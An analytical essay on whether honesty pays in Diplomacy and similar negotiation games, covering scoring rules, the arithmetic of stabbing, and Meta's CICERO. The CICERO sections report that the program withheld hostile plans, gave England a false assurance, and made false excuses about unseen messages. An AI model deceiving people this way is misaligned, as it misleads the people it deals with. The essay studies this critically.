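# Whether honesty is a winning strategy in repeated multiplayer negotiation games

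## Diplomacy, promises and what counts as winning

Allan B. Calhamer's board game Diplomacy has seven players, each of whom controls one of the great powers of Europe in the years before the First World War. They compete for 34 supply centres, map spaces that each support one army or fleet, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. The game has no dice, and chance only decides which country each player gets at the start. Every power begins with three units, except Russia with four, which is too few to conquer anybody alone, so the players negotiate alliances, trade promises of help and plan attacks together. No rule obliges them to keep their promises. Game theorists call this kind of communication cheap talk, because it is not binding and has no direct effect on payoffs.

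People disagree about whether honesty helps a player win such a game. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues reported in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that CICERO, a program they built at Meta, scored well against human players in an online league while sending largely honest messages. The rival view is that the best player tells the truth most of the time and betrays an ally when it matters most. The publisher's texts give some support to both views. In its *Quick Start Rules* (2023), Renegade Game Studios writes that a player who consistently lies ends up without willing allies. In the full rulebook, *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), it also writes that nobody survives without help, but adds that to win a player "must eventually stand alone".

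### One turn, one order

A game year has two turns of movement, spring and autumn, and each opens with negotiation. The rulebook allows half an hour before the first turn and fifteen minutes before later ones. Players go off in twos and threes and may say anything. Then each player secretly writes one order per unit, everybody reveals their orders at once, and the orders take effect together. Retreats follow, and after the autumn turn players add or remove units to match the number of centres they hold. Players may not talk during retreats or these adjustments.

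All units have the same strength, so one army cannot push another out of a space alone. It needs support from a neighbouring unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the attack. In one of the rulebook's examples, France orders its army in Marseilles to attack a German army in Burgundy and its army in Gascony to support the attack, with the second order written as "A Gas S A Mar–Bur". The attack is two against one, so the German army has to leave.

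Now suppose the army in Gascony is English. France has one army against one, so it can take Burgundy only if England orders support. England promises to, but when France attacks, England orders its army to hold. The strengths are equal, so nobody moves and France has wasted a turn. France could not have reacted to England's orders, because it had to commit its own before seeing them. The result could be worse if Germany left Burgundy that turn and England ordered its army to Marseilles. The French army would move into Burgundy, and the English army would enter the supply centre France had just left open.

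Once the players read out the orders, all seven know what the army in Gascony did, but only France and England know what England had promised. If France complains, the other five have only the word of a player who has every reason to turn them against England. This matters for any argument that relies on liars getting a bad reputation.

### Winning, drawing and scoring

A player wins Diplomacy outright by controlling 18 centres, but few games end this way. Bakhtin and colleagues note that games far more often end by agreement or at a date the organisers set beforehand. The rulebook lets the surviving players agree to a draw, which they share equally regardless of how many centres each holds.

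Calhamer defended equal shares in a draw in his 1974 essay *Objectives Other Than Winning*. A draw needs everyone's consent, so a large power that resents a tiny one's share can refuse and try to eliminate it. If the attempt fails, the tiny power must have had some advantage. Equal shares also give the smallest player a reason to keep resisting the leader. Calhamer saw that the value of a draw must be set carefully. If it is too high, people play for a draw from the start, and if it is too low, they have less reason to unite against whoever is about to win.

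Tournaments and online leagues need numerical scores because wins and draws alone cannot rank people who played at different tables. Birsan (2003) wrote in *North American Face to Face Tournament Scoring Systems* that every scoring system rates a win above any other result. The systems differ in how they score games that nobody wins. Two families of scoring systems are relevant here.

Under draw-size scoring, a solo takes all the points, the members of a draw split them equally, and everyone else gets nothing. With 100 points at stake, each player in a four-way draw scores 25. Under sum-of-squares scoring, a solo also takes everything, but in any other game a player's share depends on centres held at the end. For a player with *c* centres it is

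score = 100 × *c*² ÷ (sum of the squares of all players' centres).

The blog series *Tournament Scoring* (2020) describes a game that ended with England on 12 centres, Russia on 9, Turkey on 8 and Italy on 5, and then covers what happens if England takes one more centre from Russia. England could do this by attacking Russia on the last turn after the two had been allies.

| Power | Centres | Draw-size score | Sum-of-squares score |
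|---|---|---|---|
| England | 12 → 13 | 25 → 25 | 45.9 → 52.5 |
| Russia | 9 → 8 | 25 → 25 | 25.8 → 19.9 |
| Turkey | 8 → 8 | 25 → 25 | 20.4 → 19.9 |
| Italy | 5 → 5 | 25 → 25 | 8.0 → 7.8 |

The same act earns England nothing under one rule and 6.6 points under the other.

For a betrayal that completes a solo the order reverses. Calhamer describes a postal game that stood at 17, 11 and 6 centres. A three-way draw would have given the leader 33.3 points by draw size and 64.8 by sum of squares, and one more centre would have meant 100 under either. So tricking an opponent out of that single centre was worth about 67 points on the first scale and 35 on the second. (The leader did not get it. The player with 11 could have locked in second place by handing over a centre, but cared only for a win or a draw, and the two smaller powers held the line together.)

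*Tournament Scoring* (2020), in its instalment on draw-size scoring, reports that players seldom break an alliance to try for a solo, because a place in the draw is a respectable result and few will risk it. Instead they practise "draw-whittling", jointly eliminating small survivors so that fewer people share the draw. In a position of 12, 11, 10 and 1 centres, removing the one-centre power lifts each of the other three from 25 points to 33.3 by draw size, so they can agree on it. By sum of squares, if the leader makes the capture, the leader climbs from 39.3 to 43.3 and the other two lose a point or two each. A player who opened the webDiplomacy forum thread *Moderate scoring systems* complained of the same incentives in a sum-of-squares game, saying that those with one or two centres had basically nothing to fight for, while the strong squabbled over centres of no strategic use.

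The way an event combines game scores also affects how risky betrayal is. NADF's *World DipCon 2025 Tournament Rules and Scoring* (2024) counts a player's best two of three qualifying rounds, plus a fourth. Players can therefore drop one bad qualifying result, so a failed betrayal there can do less damage to their total than in a league that averages every game. Because success depends on the scoring rule and the opponents, this report calls a strategy "winning" if it raises a player's expected score against a stated set of opponents under a stated rule.

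### Lies, changed minds, silence and stabs

In the Gascony example, England tells France that its army will support the attack on Burgundy. If England has already decided to hold, the message is a lie, because it doesn't match what England plans when sending it. If England meant it but orders the army to hold after Germany makes a better offer ten minutes later, the message was honest, but England has still broken its promise.

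France cannot tell these cases apart by looking at the orders. It cannot even rule out a mistake in writing them, since a support order has to match the supported move exactly and a unit with an illegal order stands still. Players know that a mistake makes a useful excuse. webDiplomacy's *Rulebook* generally allows lying, but forbids players to pretend that the site garbled their orders, because moderators then waste time looking for the bug.

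England might also have kept quiet. If France asks whether Marseilles is safe, England can write back about the North Sea or not reply at all. England then says nothing false, though France may go on believing something that England knows is wrong. CICERO had a filter with this effect. It blocked messages that would lower the program's expected score, such as those that revealed an attack to its target. England might also change its mind about a deal and choose not to tell France, despite having time to do so. Its original message still counts as honest by the definition above, but that doesn't help France.

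A player can also attack an ally without having told them anything false. For example, England and France have been allies for four years, and England has kept every specific promise. It has made no promise about this autumn, when it takes Marseilles from France. Players call this a stab, which means an attack on someone who had reason to expect peace or help, whether or not the attacker lied. The *Site Rules* of Backstabbr, another online host, list lying to an ally, breaking a promise and coordinating an attack as separate items, and treat all three as fair play.

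These distinctions limit what the evidence can show. A player who never lies can still stab an ally, so a record of truthful messages does not prove loyalty. A count of broken promises will include changes of mind and clerical errors, and will miss lies that involve no promise, such as an invented story about what Turkey is planning. Bakhtin and colleagues ran into this problem when they prepared human games as training data. A player's final orders could differ from an earlier message because the message was dishonest or because later talk had changed the plan, and they needed a separate remedy for each.

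### Who is around to remember

A lie hurts the liar later only if someone who remembers it can act on it, which is usually possible within a single game. CICERO's games ran to the end of 1908, giving each player sixteen rounds of negotiation with the same six people. A player deceived in 1902 has several game years to refuse support or side with the liar's enemies, but a player deceived on the last turn has no time to respond. Because the end date is fixed, everyone knows which turn will be the last.

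Players can also remember earlier games when they meet again under their own names, in a club or over a tournament weekend. *The Ethics of Diplomacy Part 3* (2020) observes that someone you betrayed last time will find it easy to distrust you now. In theory, this should discourage lying, but online hosts prohibit much of this carryover between games. PlayDiplomacy's *Site Rules* ban cross-game alliances and favours, as well as threats to retaliate in a future game for events in the current one. Backstabbr tells players not to carry grudges over. webDiplomacy bars anyone from joining a game already intending to ally with or attack someone from an earlier one.

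*On Metagaming*, by an organiser of such games, concedes, however, that players will inevitably make private use of what they know about each other, and that a ban on this can't be enforced. After trouble in three of the first four games of one series, the organiser began to offer an anonymous game alongside each named one. The blog post *After the Game* (2015) proposes letting a player's general reputation for keeping their word carry over between games, but not a deal or feud between two particular people. Many players would probably accept this rule. If they do, honesty can still help a player in later games, but only through that general reputation, not through private arrangements to reward or punish.

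In an anonymous pool, the same few dozen people may play one another repeatedly without knowing it. CICERO played 82 people over 40 games in a league that hid usernames during games. A player who is lied to in such a pool cannot recognize the liar in the next game. The victim may become warier of strangers in general, but that affects everyone in the pool, and the liar bears only a small share of the harm. Success in an anonymous league is therefore some evidence about trust built within a single game, but very little about reputation across games.

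### Three claims in one phrase

"Honesty wins" may mean that an honest player beat a particular group of opponents. CICERO's result is an example. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, where an equal share among seven players would be 14.3%. This result applies to those opponents, with five-minute negotiations and sum-of-squares scoring. It also reflects the performance of the whole program, including its tactics, and honest messages were one part of that program.

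A game theorist may instead mean that honesty is an equilibrium: if all seven players are honest, none of them can gain by starting to lie. Honesty may do well against a field without meeting this standard, because a clever liar could have done better still at the same table. An equilibrium strategy also need not do well against a field. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that it protects its user from losing in balanced two-player contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, but not in games with more players. They had seen a similar problem with a program that learned by playing against itself. It was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy without talk but did poorly at tables with several humans, because its habits did not fit what potential allies expected.

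The phrase may also mean that honesty scores well on average over the many kinds of opponent a player could meet. That average depends on the mix of opponents, and the scoring limits how much honesty can raise it. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes the game as zero-sum despite its cooperation, and under both scoring rules above the points in each game add up to 100. Seven players drawing countries at random would therefore average 14.3 points each, whether all were honest or all were liars. Honest dealing in trade can leave everyone richer, but in Diplomacy it can raise scores only by letting some players coordinate better than the rest and take centres from them. If everyone is equally honest, there are no such outsiders to take centres from.

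## Meta's case that honesty won games for CICERO

If honesty pays only by helping some players coordinate better than the rest, a case for honesty has to explain why truthful players end up among those who coordinate well. CICERO's makers thought the reason was trust. In Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, Noam Brown, one of the Meta researchers, says that beginners see Diplomacy as a game about deception, while experienced players call it a game about trust.

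### Why a liar should run out of allies

The argument begins with the support order, which a neighbour has to give before finding out whether the favour will be returned. People take that risk for players they believe. Meta AI's *AI at Meta presents Cicero* gives an example from a game in which CICERO, as Germany, had been at war with France. CICERO wanted Munich back and Holland left alone. In return, France asked for Liverpool and for Germany not to attack London, and then agreed to leave Munich in the autumn. Neither side could enforce the deal, and France would have kept its army in Munich if it had expected to be cheated.

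Reassurance depends on trust in the same way. In No Priors' *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans*, Brown recalls a player who was nervous about CICERO's units near the border. CICERO was planning to move in the other direction, so it replied that it understood the worry and gave its word that it would not attack. A neighbour who believes such a message can send units elsewhere, which suits both players, but the message would not work if it came from a known liar.

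A lie about this turn's orders comes out within minutes, when everybody reveals their moves, and the victim can then look for another partner. Brown said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Noam Brown* that people do this when a relationship isn't reciprocal. They may also retaliate, even when doing so doesn't help them. He described a common position in which several weak players must unite against a leader. A program that reasons only about scores will help hold the line against the leader, but it will use any spare unit to grab centres from its partners, on the assumption that they would rather have a small score than none. Human partners get angry at the unfairness, and Brown thought a program had to account for that anger even if it was irrational.

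Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who worked on CICERO, came to a similar view through his own play. He told an interviewer that lying is usually counterproductive, especially when done for a quick gain. A double-cross may win a player one more fleet, but the traitor then struggles to find allies who will share information. Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, agrees that most elite players avoid lies, and says this is partly because reputations follow players from one tournament to the next. That reputation effect could not have helped CICERO, which played in a league that hid players' names.

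Markus Zijlstra, another expert player on the CICERO team, makes a narrower claim. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as saying that players must lie sparingly for their lies to be effective, because each lie makes the victim less likely to believe them in future. This is a reason to lie rarely rather than never, and it even implies that a player with a clean record can lie more effectively.

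### How CICERO's words followed its plans

CICERO had a planner that chose moves and a language model that wrote messages. The planner gave the language model an "intent", which consisted of the orders CICERO currently planned to give and the orders it was trying to get the recipient to give. If CICERO planned to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's help, the language model might write a request for support into Bulgaria.

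To train the model to follow intents, Bakhtin and colleagues had to attach an intent to each of nearly 13 million messages from human games, some of which were lies. If they had attached the orders the sender really gave, the model would have learned from liars that a promise of support goes with a plan to attack. So they trained a second model to guess which orders a message implied if the sender meant it. They left out of its training data the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, based on an estimate of how likely the next turn was to open with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They then used the second model's guesses as the intents, so a liar's promise of support was paired with a support order, and CICERO learned to promise support when it planned to give it.

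Expert players on the team judged messages in 126 positions, before any filtering, and found that 83.3% agreed with the program's plan without intents and 92.9% with them. A filter then blocked messages that would make CICERO's planned orders seem less likely to a reader. In a sample of 1,013 messages from an early version's games against people, 20 contradicted the plan, and the filter caught 65% of those.

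Still, CICERO's honesty was limited. The planner supplied its real plan for the current turn only. To save time, the intent for later turns came from a model that imitated the plans people usually talk about, so a promise about next year was not based on any calculation. The planner also started again whenever CICERO sent or received a message, and CICERO played the latest choice at the deadline, so its move could differ from a plan it had described earlier.

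Earlier promises did carry some weight in that choice. CICERO picked the set of orders *a* with the highest value of

expected score(*a*) + 0.003 × ln *p*(*a*).

The expected score runs from 0 to 1, and *p*(*a*) is the estimated probability that a human player would give those orders after the same conversation. Suppose a human who had made CICERO's promise is estimated to be a hundred times as likely to keep it as to break it. Keeping it then earns a bonus of 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014, so CICERO breaks the promise if doing so raises its expected score by more than 1.4 points out of 100. In the sum-of-squares example, England's last-turn attack on Russia was worth 6.6 points.

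No term in this formula represents the trust that a broken promise would later lose. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO reasoned about dialogue only through its effect on the current turn's moves, and did not model how it might affect relationships over a whole game. This is hard to reconcile with Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), which describes a program that can work out whose support it will need later and try to win that person over. CICERO's designers built honesty in because they believed it helps a player win, so CICERO did not discover this itself.

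A model that only imitated human players was easy to fool. Playing England in one test position, it gave a 94% probability to sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked it for agreeing to go to Belgium instead. The model had never agreed to this, but it moved 85% of its probability to Belgium. CICERO's planner removed this weakness by checking whether a suggested move served CICERO's own interests.

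### The league result

CICERO played 40 games on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' average, which placed it tenth of 83. Six of the nine people above it had played only one game. CICERO came fourth among the 46 participants who played more than one game, the basis for Meta's statement that it ranked in the top 10%, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

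Fourteen of CICERO's opponents averaged a score of zero, while the one regular player who finished ahead of it averaged 35.1% over eleven games. Bakhtin and colleagues do not report how often that player lied, so the ranking cannot show that honest play was the best strategy available.

Sum-of-squares scoring and the fixed end date both favoured late betrayal. CICERO did well under them despite being designed not to lie about its plans, which supports Meta's case. But the rules also let CICERO attack an ally without lying, and nothing in its design prevented that.

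The five-minute negotiations probably helped deceivers too. A player negotiating with six others has less than a minute for each, which leaves little time to compare stories or question a vague promise. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure also kept players from wondering about CICERO's odd messages, and they expect longer negotiations to be harder for CICERO.

CICERO also benefited from passing for a human. Brown told Popular Science that in an earlier league without conversation, players knew every game contained one program and tried to identify and eliminate it. In CICERO's league, Meta kept the program's presence secret until the research was over, so people gave it the trust they would give a human stranger.

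### Silences, excuses and broken promises

Bakhtin and colleagues compare warning the target of an attack to announcing a plan to play rock in rock-paper-scissors. To keep CICERO from sending such warnings, a filter estimated how each possible message would change the recipient's orders and, through them, CICERO's score. When the choice of message mattered enough, CICERO took eight candidates, discarded the three with the lowest estimated value and sent one of the others at random.

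According to Zijlstra, other players saw CICERO stop writing to them once it had decided to stab them or do something else they would resent, because the filter rejected every honest message it could produce. (The published rule keeps five of the eight candidate messages, so other filters may have contributed.) Zijlstra also says CICERO sometimes went quiet when an ally rejected its plan and proposed one that was worse for CICERO.

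On the following turn, CICERO would often apologise, saying that it had not seen the message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes that it picked this up from human games, where people often say such things after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well, as long as CICERO did not use it repeatedly on the same person. Players tended to forgive the move as an understandable mistake and keep cooperating, which left CICERO much better off.

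On Zijlstra's account, CICERO had seen the message and kept quiet because an honest reply would have hurt it. The checks on its honesty did not catch the excuse because an intent describes moves on the board, and the excuse was about reading messages. The researchers knew that the language model made up stories about its personal life and about trouble with the website. They blocked roughly a hundred words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", but no such list can cover every story.

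This testimony from a member of CICERO's own team is awkward for Meta's argument, because a false statement helped the program. It helped on the condition Zijlstra sets for all lies, that the same victim doesn't hear them too often. He doesn't say how often this happened, so the excuse could explain a good part of CICERO's score or almost none of it.

Park and colleagues, in *AI Deception* (2023), accuse CICERO of worse. They use messages from its games to dispute a claim by Mike Lewis, another of the Meta researchers, that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. In their view, an honest commitment must be sincere when made and then kept, and they give cases where CICERO failed on each count. In one game CICERO, as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. In another, as Austria, it justified turning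 on a player by saying it had expected that player to take guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. They conclude that AI systems can learn to deceive even when their builders try to make them honest.

Meta's researchers had answered some of this criticism before it appeared. They conceded that CICERO occasionally contradicted its own plans but treated these cases as errors. In one example from their announcement, CICERO asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the move, which suggests a mistake rather than a deliberate lie. Because CICERO replanned after every message, it could also make a promise that matched its plan and then change the plan. The Austrian case may be an example of this, in which CICERO broke a promise but had not lied when making it.

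The North Sea promise is harder to excuse, because CICERO had already agreed to the invasion when it reassured England. The weak control over promises about later turns might explain it, in which case CICERO did not set out to trick England, but England was in just as much danger. Judging whether honest play wins depends on what the other players were led to believe, and some of them believed false assurances that helped CICERO.

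Brown defends withholding information more openly. He told Popular Science that "deception exists on a spectrum", that the team filtered out the most extreme forms because they did not help, and that CICERO would still withhold information strategically. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he asked whether a player who fails to mention one order out of ten has lied, and said the line was hard to draw. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) draws it by what a system causes others to accept, whatever its designers intended. By that standard CICERO was deceptive, since it hid hostile plans from their targets.

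Judged only by the messages it sent, CICERO was mostly honest about its current moves, much less reliable about later ones, and sometimes dishonest about why it had not replied. Park and colleagues chose their examples to make a point, so the examples cannot show how often CICERO misled people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that human players in later games marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, though they may have been wrong about many of them.

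### Whether anyone tried a lying CICERO

Brown has said in two interviews that lying hurt the program. According to Popular Science, early versions were more openly deceptive and did quite poorly, but played much better once the researchers added filters to make them lie less. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Brown said the team tried to filter out messages that were basically lies, because lying "would make the bot perform worse in the long run".

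These remarks are the most direct evidence for Meta's case, but they are thin. Popular Science gives no scores, number of games or description of the opponents. Early versions of a program usually differ from later ones in many ways besides honesty. CICERO's filters also removed many messages for reasons unrelated to lying. In the league, the filters for nonsense alone rejected 53% of the messages they checked. An early version that contradicted its plans at random would also have suffered all the harm of lying without choosing lies that benefited it, so its failure is little evidence of how a player who lies once, at a good moment, would do.

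A comparison in the 2022 paper comes closer. For each version of CICERO they tested, Bakhtin and colleagues simulated 280 games against six copies of a program that imitated human players. One version wrote its messages without intents and with every filter off, so nothing tied its messages to its plans. An equal share among the seven players would again be 14.3%.

| Version of CICERO | Average score against six imitators |
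|---|---|
| Standard | 32.0% |
| No intents and no filters | 35.5% |
| No nonsense filters | 35.8% |
| No messages sent | 13.7% |
| About four times as many messages | 50.4% |

The version without intents did no worse than the standard one and may have done better, although the ranges given by their margins of error (1.8 and 1.7 points) just meet. Against six copies of CICERO, it scored 14.5%, which is within the margin of error of an equal share.

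Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the imitators were poor at judging conversation. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to be friends, and the imitators had learned to treat any talkative player as a friend. Switching off the filters let CICERO send more messages, which was enough to raise its score. Opponents that respond only to the number of messages, not their content, cannot punish a lie, so these games neither support nor refute Meta's argument. They were also the only published games in which CICERO could send messages that departed from its plans.

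Meta also has evidence from a Diplomacy expert, who read five games that CICERO played against itself and looked at the messages its plan filter had blocked. The expert found no case in which a blocked contradiction would have helped CICERO. This suggests that accidental falsehoods are useless, as one would expect, since the language model did not generate them for their effect on anybody.

A proper test would enter two programs in the same league, with the same planner, fluency and number of messages. One would always state its real plan or keep quiet. The other could lie about its plan whenever it expected to gain, after allowing for the help it would lose if the deceived player found out. Bakhtin and colleagues don't report results for a version of CICERO that could lie, so the 25.8% score doesn't show what honesty contributed.

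### Whether trust brought cooperation

The league games can be used to check one step of the argument, whether trust led to cooperation. Meta AI said in its announcement that people often favoured working with CICERO over other human players. If so, CICERO should have exchanged a lot of well-coordinated support with them.

Bakhtin and colleagues counted how often one player supported another's move and the other player then made it. CICERO gave or received 2.6 such supports per game. The researchers also calculated that the orders CICERO would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had spoken, would have produced 2.1. A strong program that ignores dialogue would have managed 1.6. Talking therefore helped CICERO coordinate, but the human players in the same games averaged 3.5, about a third more than CICERO. Clumsy or confusing messages may explain some of that gap, but one would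 expect the most trusted player at the table to exchange at least as many supports as the others.

CICERO therefore scored twice as much as its opponents while coordinating less than they did, which suggests that much of its advantage came from its choice of moves. When the paper came out, Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiation at the University of Southern California, raised this possibility in USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022). He questioned how much the dialogue had contributed, as opposed to the planning, given that experts had rated about 10% of the messages as inconsistent with CICERO's plan or with the position. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* reports that in later games against people, restricting or removing CICERO's messages made no significant difference to its high score. If CICERO could do as well without talking, its honesty can't have earned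 it many points, and the league result shows only that a program with very good tactics could score well while lying very little.

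## The case for a well-timed betrayal

Players who favour a well-timed betrayal can accept most of what Meta's researchers say about trust, including that someone who lies every turn soon has nobody to work with. They disagree about the end of the game. In their view, a player should stay loyal to an ally for many game years, then betray them once, when the ally holds centres the player needs and can no longer defend those centres.

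In *Introduction to Diplomacy*, Calhamer (1975) says that two allies with 18 units between them have good chances, because everyone else combined has only 16. But if the pair conquer the rest of the board and split it evenly, they have 17 centres each, and either can get the eighteenth needed for a solo win only by taking it from the other. Calhamer also thought that the great majority of positions are draws with best play, so a solo win usually requires somebody to make a mistake.

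An ally's trust can give a player a reason to betray them. *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory* describes a position in which France and Germany have emptied their shared border to attack Britain, and are winning slowly against a stubborn defence. France can keep attacking Britain, or it can make a secret deal with Britain and attack Germany. The alliance is strong because the two trusted each other enough to leave the border undefended, but this also makes Germany an easy target.

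Sharp, in *The Game of Diplomacy* (1978), describes a master of this style, a genial man called Steve Doubleday. He gave struggling novices friendly advice, sympathised when their plans went wrong, and attacked at "the one moment when no defence or retaliation was possible". Sharp could not recall Doubleday losing any game that Sharp had watched or played in. Several victims, including Sharp, trusted him again in later games. This account rests on one acquaintance's memory, but if it is accurate, Doubleday could betray people and still find allies.

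### When to strike

The strategy writers agree that small stabs are a mistake. Calhamer's rule is "Never stab for one unit", and he advises attacking only when the victim will be too weak to retaliate. Keith Hazelton, in *To Stab or Not To Stab?*, makes that his one golden rule, and adds that a stab which turns everyone else against the attacker probably isn't worth it. Pulsipher (1982) writes in *The Art of Negotiation in Diplomacy* that an expert attacks an ally to virtually destroy a country, not to pick up a few centres.

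They disagree more about timing. Doug Beyerlein, in *Stabbing Made Easy*, approves of two kinds of stab. One guarantees the win, so nobody can retaliate. The other is an opening attack that quickly cripples a neighbour while the other players are stuck in slow wars. He advises against stabbing mid-game for two or three centres, because the attacker also loses the ally's help against everyone else. Pulsipher is warier of early stabs, since the other players may remember them for the rest of the game.

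The season matters too. New units arrive only after autumn, so Calhamer recommends autumn for an attack that captures centres immediately, and spring for one that takes two moves. Sharp, in *The Art Of Diplomacy*, prefers spring because victims are less likely to expect it then.

In *Stabbing*, Andrew Goff analyses a position in which England and France are allied in spring 1907. England can turn on France and gain three centres within the year, with nearly every move guaranteed to succeed. Goff would not do it, because he calculates that England would stop growing at 13 to 16 centres. It could not capture Portugal, Spain or Marseilles, and the eastern powers could form a stalemate line, an arrangement of units that no number of attackers can break because they cannot all reach the front.

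If England leaves France alone, French attacks in the Mediterranean might break the defensive line there and let English armies through. England could then stab France when it needed two more centres and had five within reach. If it stabbed early, it would probably need four more and have none within reach. Goff, who has said that lying is usually counterproductive, therefore wants to delay the betrayal until it can win the game. He also suggests telling an ally about a stab you chose not to make, because this honesty makes many players less suspicious and so easier to attack later.

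### The odds a stab needs

Suppose a player can accept a two-way draw, worth 0.5, or stab the ally and try for a solo, worth 1. A failed stab is worth 0.2 on average. If the stab succeeds with probability *p*, its expected value is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.2.

This exceeds 0.5 when *p* is greater than 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 0.375, so a stab can be the right choice even if it fails more often than it succeeds.

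The value of a failed stab depends on the victim. Assume that the players still agree to the original draw after a failure, unless the victim retaliates so effectively that the attacker scores nothing. If the victim does this with probability *r*, a failed stab is worth 0.5 × (1 − *r*), and the figure of 0.2 corresponds to *r* = 0.6. For a draw worth *D* to the attacker, the break-even chance of success is

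*p* = *Dr* ÷ (1 − *D* + *Dr*).

The table applies this to the leader in three positions, two of which appeared earlier in the discussion of scoring.

| Draw the leader gives up | Scoring rule | Value of draw | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way, 17–17 | Either | 0.50 | 17% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Three-way, 17–11–6 | Draw size | 0.33 | 9% | 23% | 33% |
| Three-way, 17–11–6 | Sum of squares | 0.65 | 27% | 52% | 65% |
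| Four-way, 12–9–8–5 | Draw size | 0.25 | 6% | 17% | 25% |
| Four-way, 12–9–8–5 | Sum of squares | 0.46 | 14% | 34% | 46% |

Hazelton's golden rule describes the case where the victim cannot retaliate at all. The threshold is then zero, because the attacker can try for the solo and still fall back on the draw. Sum-of-squares scoring makes leaders more cautious, since they already earn a large share of the points. It makes players with few centres less cautious, since they have less to lose by gambling, though they also have little chance of a solo.

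These percentages seem to justify far more betrayal than players attempt under draw-size scoring. *Tournament Scoring* reported that few players under that system risk a place in the draw, probably because most solo attempts have poor odds. Reaching 18 centres usually takes several turns after the first attack, and every other player has a reason to help the victim. Calhamer expected the leader's final rush to begin at about 14 centres, when the leader has on average three and a half units for each centre it still needs, compared with one at nine centres.

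Players also value draws differently. Pulsipher divides them into "drawers", for whom a draw is the best result short of winning, and "placers", who would rather finish second behind a winner than share a draw. Surveys in his day found that a large minority of postal players leaned towards being placers. A betrayed placer may accept an offer of second place instead of helping to stop the attacker, which lowers *r*. Some placers would even "rather die than draw", so their *D* is close to zero and almost any stab looks worthwhile to them.

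Potential victims can raise the threshold by keeping one or two units at home. Calhamer says many players do, although it slows their advance on other fronts. A reserve makes the stab less likely to succeed and leaves the victim units to retaliate with. The threshold also rises, from 0.375 to 0.5, if a stab loses the attacker 0.1 in future scores whether or not it works.

The hardest number to estimate is *p*. Sharp describes a postal game in which he played Germany and was attacking France alongside Italy. France suggested that he attack Russia instead, and Sharp agreed. France then told Italy that Germany was deserting it, and evidently warned Russia too. Russia easily repelled the German attack, French armies invaded Germany from the rear, and Sharp never recovered. A stab that depends on a new partner can fail because that partner reveals the plan, so an attacker who considers only the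 positions on the board will overestimate *p*.

### So Long Sucker

In Diplomacy, allies can avoid the final fight by agreeing to a draw. In 1950, the game theorists Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik invented a game that allows only one winner. *So Long Sucker* (Hausner et al., 1964) gives its rules.

Four players each start with seven chips of their own colour. On a turn, a player places a chip on the table or on top of a pile, then chooses who moves next from the players whose colours are not in that pile. If all four colours are there, the turn goes to the player whose most recent chip lies deepest. If two chips in a row are the same colour, the owner of that colour captures the pile, removes one chip from the game, keeps the rest and takes the next turn. Captured chips of other colours are prisoners, which their holder can play, destroy or give away. Anyone who receives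 the turn with no chips is out, unless another player donates a prisoner. The last player left wins.

Players depend on one another for turns and for rescue, so they make deals. *So Long Sucker* (De Carufel and Jerade, 2024) gives an example in which Yellow is running short of chips. Red asks Yellow to play a blue chip on an empty space and pass Red the turn, and promises in return to capture a different pile and give Yellow the yellow chip in it. Yellow has to act first, and the rules don't force Red to hand over the chip afterwards. But players may not confer away from the table, so the other two hear the deal and, unlike bystanders in Diplomacy, will know if Red cheats.

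Shubik (2017), in *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955*, recalls that a winner had to form coalitions and also double-cross a partner at some point. The 1964 preface only claims that reneging "may be to the advantage of a player". That weaker claim is justified, because the rules require the winner to outlast every ally, which is possible without deceiving one. For example, two players could agree to cooperate until the other two are out and then fight each other, and the winner would not have broken any promise.

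Shubik also describes a game in which Nash double-crossed John McCarthy, later one of the founders of artificial intelligence. McCarthy was furious and used his few remaining moves to punish Nash. Nash protested that McCarthy had no reason to be annoyed, because a little calculation would have shown him that the double-cross was in Nash's interest. In Burnett's *The Games Game Theorists Play*, neither man wins.

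Nash needed to know what McCarthy would do with his remaining moves. He may have assumed that a player with nothing to gain from revenge would not take it, so that *r* in the table was close to zero. The group named the answer "McCarthy's revenge rule": a player who cannot win because of a double-cross should try to make the double-crosser lose too.

Diplomacy players differ in how they respond to betrayal. Sharp complains about a type he calls the Armoured Duck, who will fight a former attacker to the death even when a new alliance would help them both. But when Sharp betrayed an ally of five game years, the victim wrote back "Ouch! That hurt" and suggested moves for the next season, and Sharp eased off. A player considering a betrayal would like to know in advance how the ally will respond.

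### Whether a stab needs a lie

The case for betrayal is not by itself a case for lying, because England can attack France without ever having promised peace. *How to Play Diplomacy Part 4* (2018) calls such an attack deceitful but not a lie. It advises players to deceive regularly and lie only occasionally, because an outright lie destroys whatever trust they have.

Calhamer, who designed Diplomacy, did not regard lying as its main attraction. In *The Invention of Diplomacy*, he says that the freedom to lie came up "almost incidentally". He allowed it because it was realistic and because he thought forcing players to keep their alliances would have filled the game with contract law.

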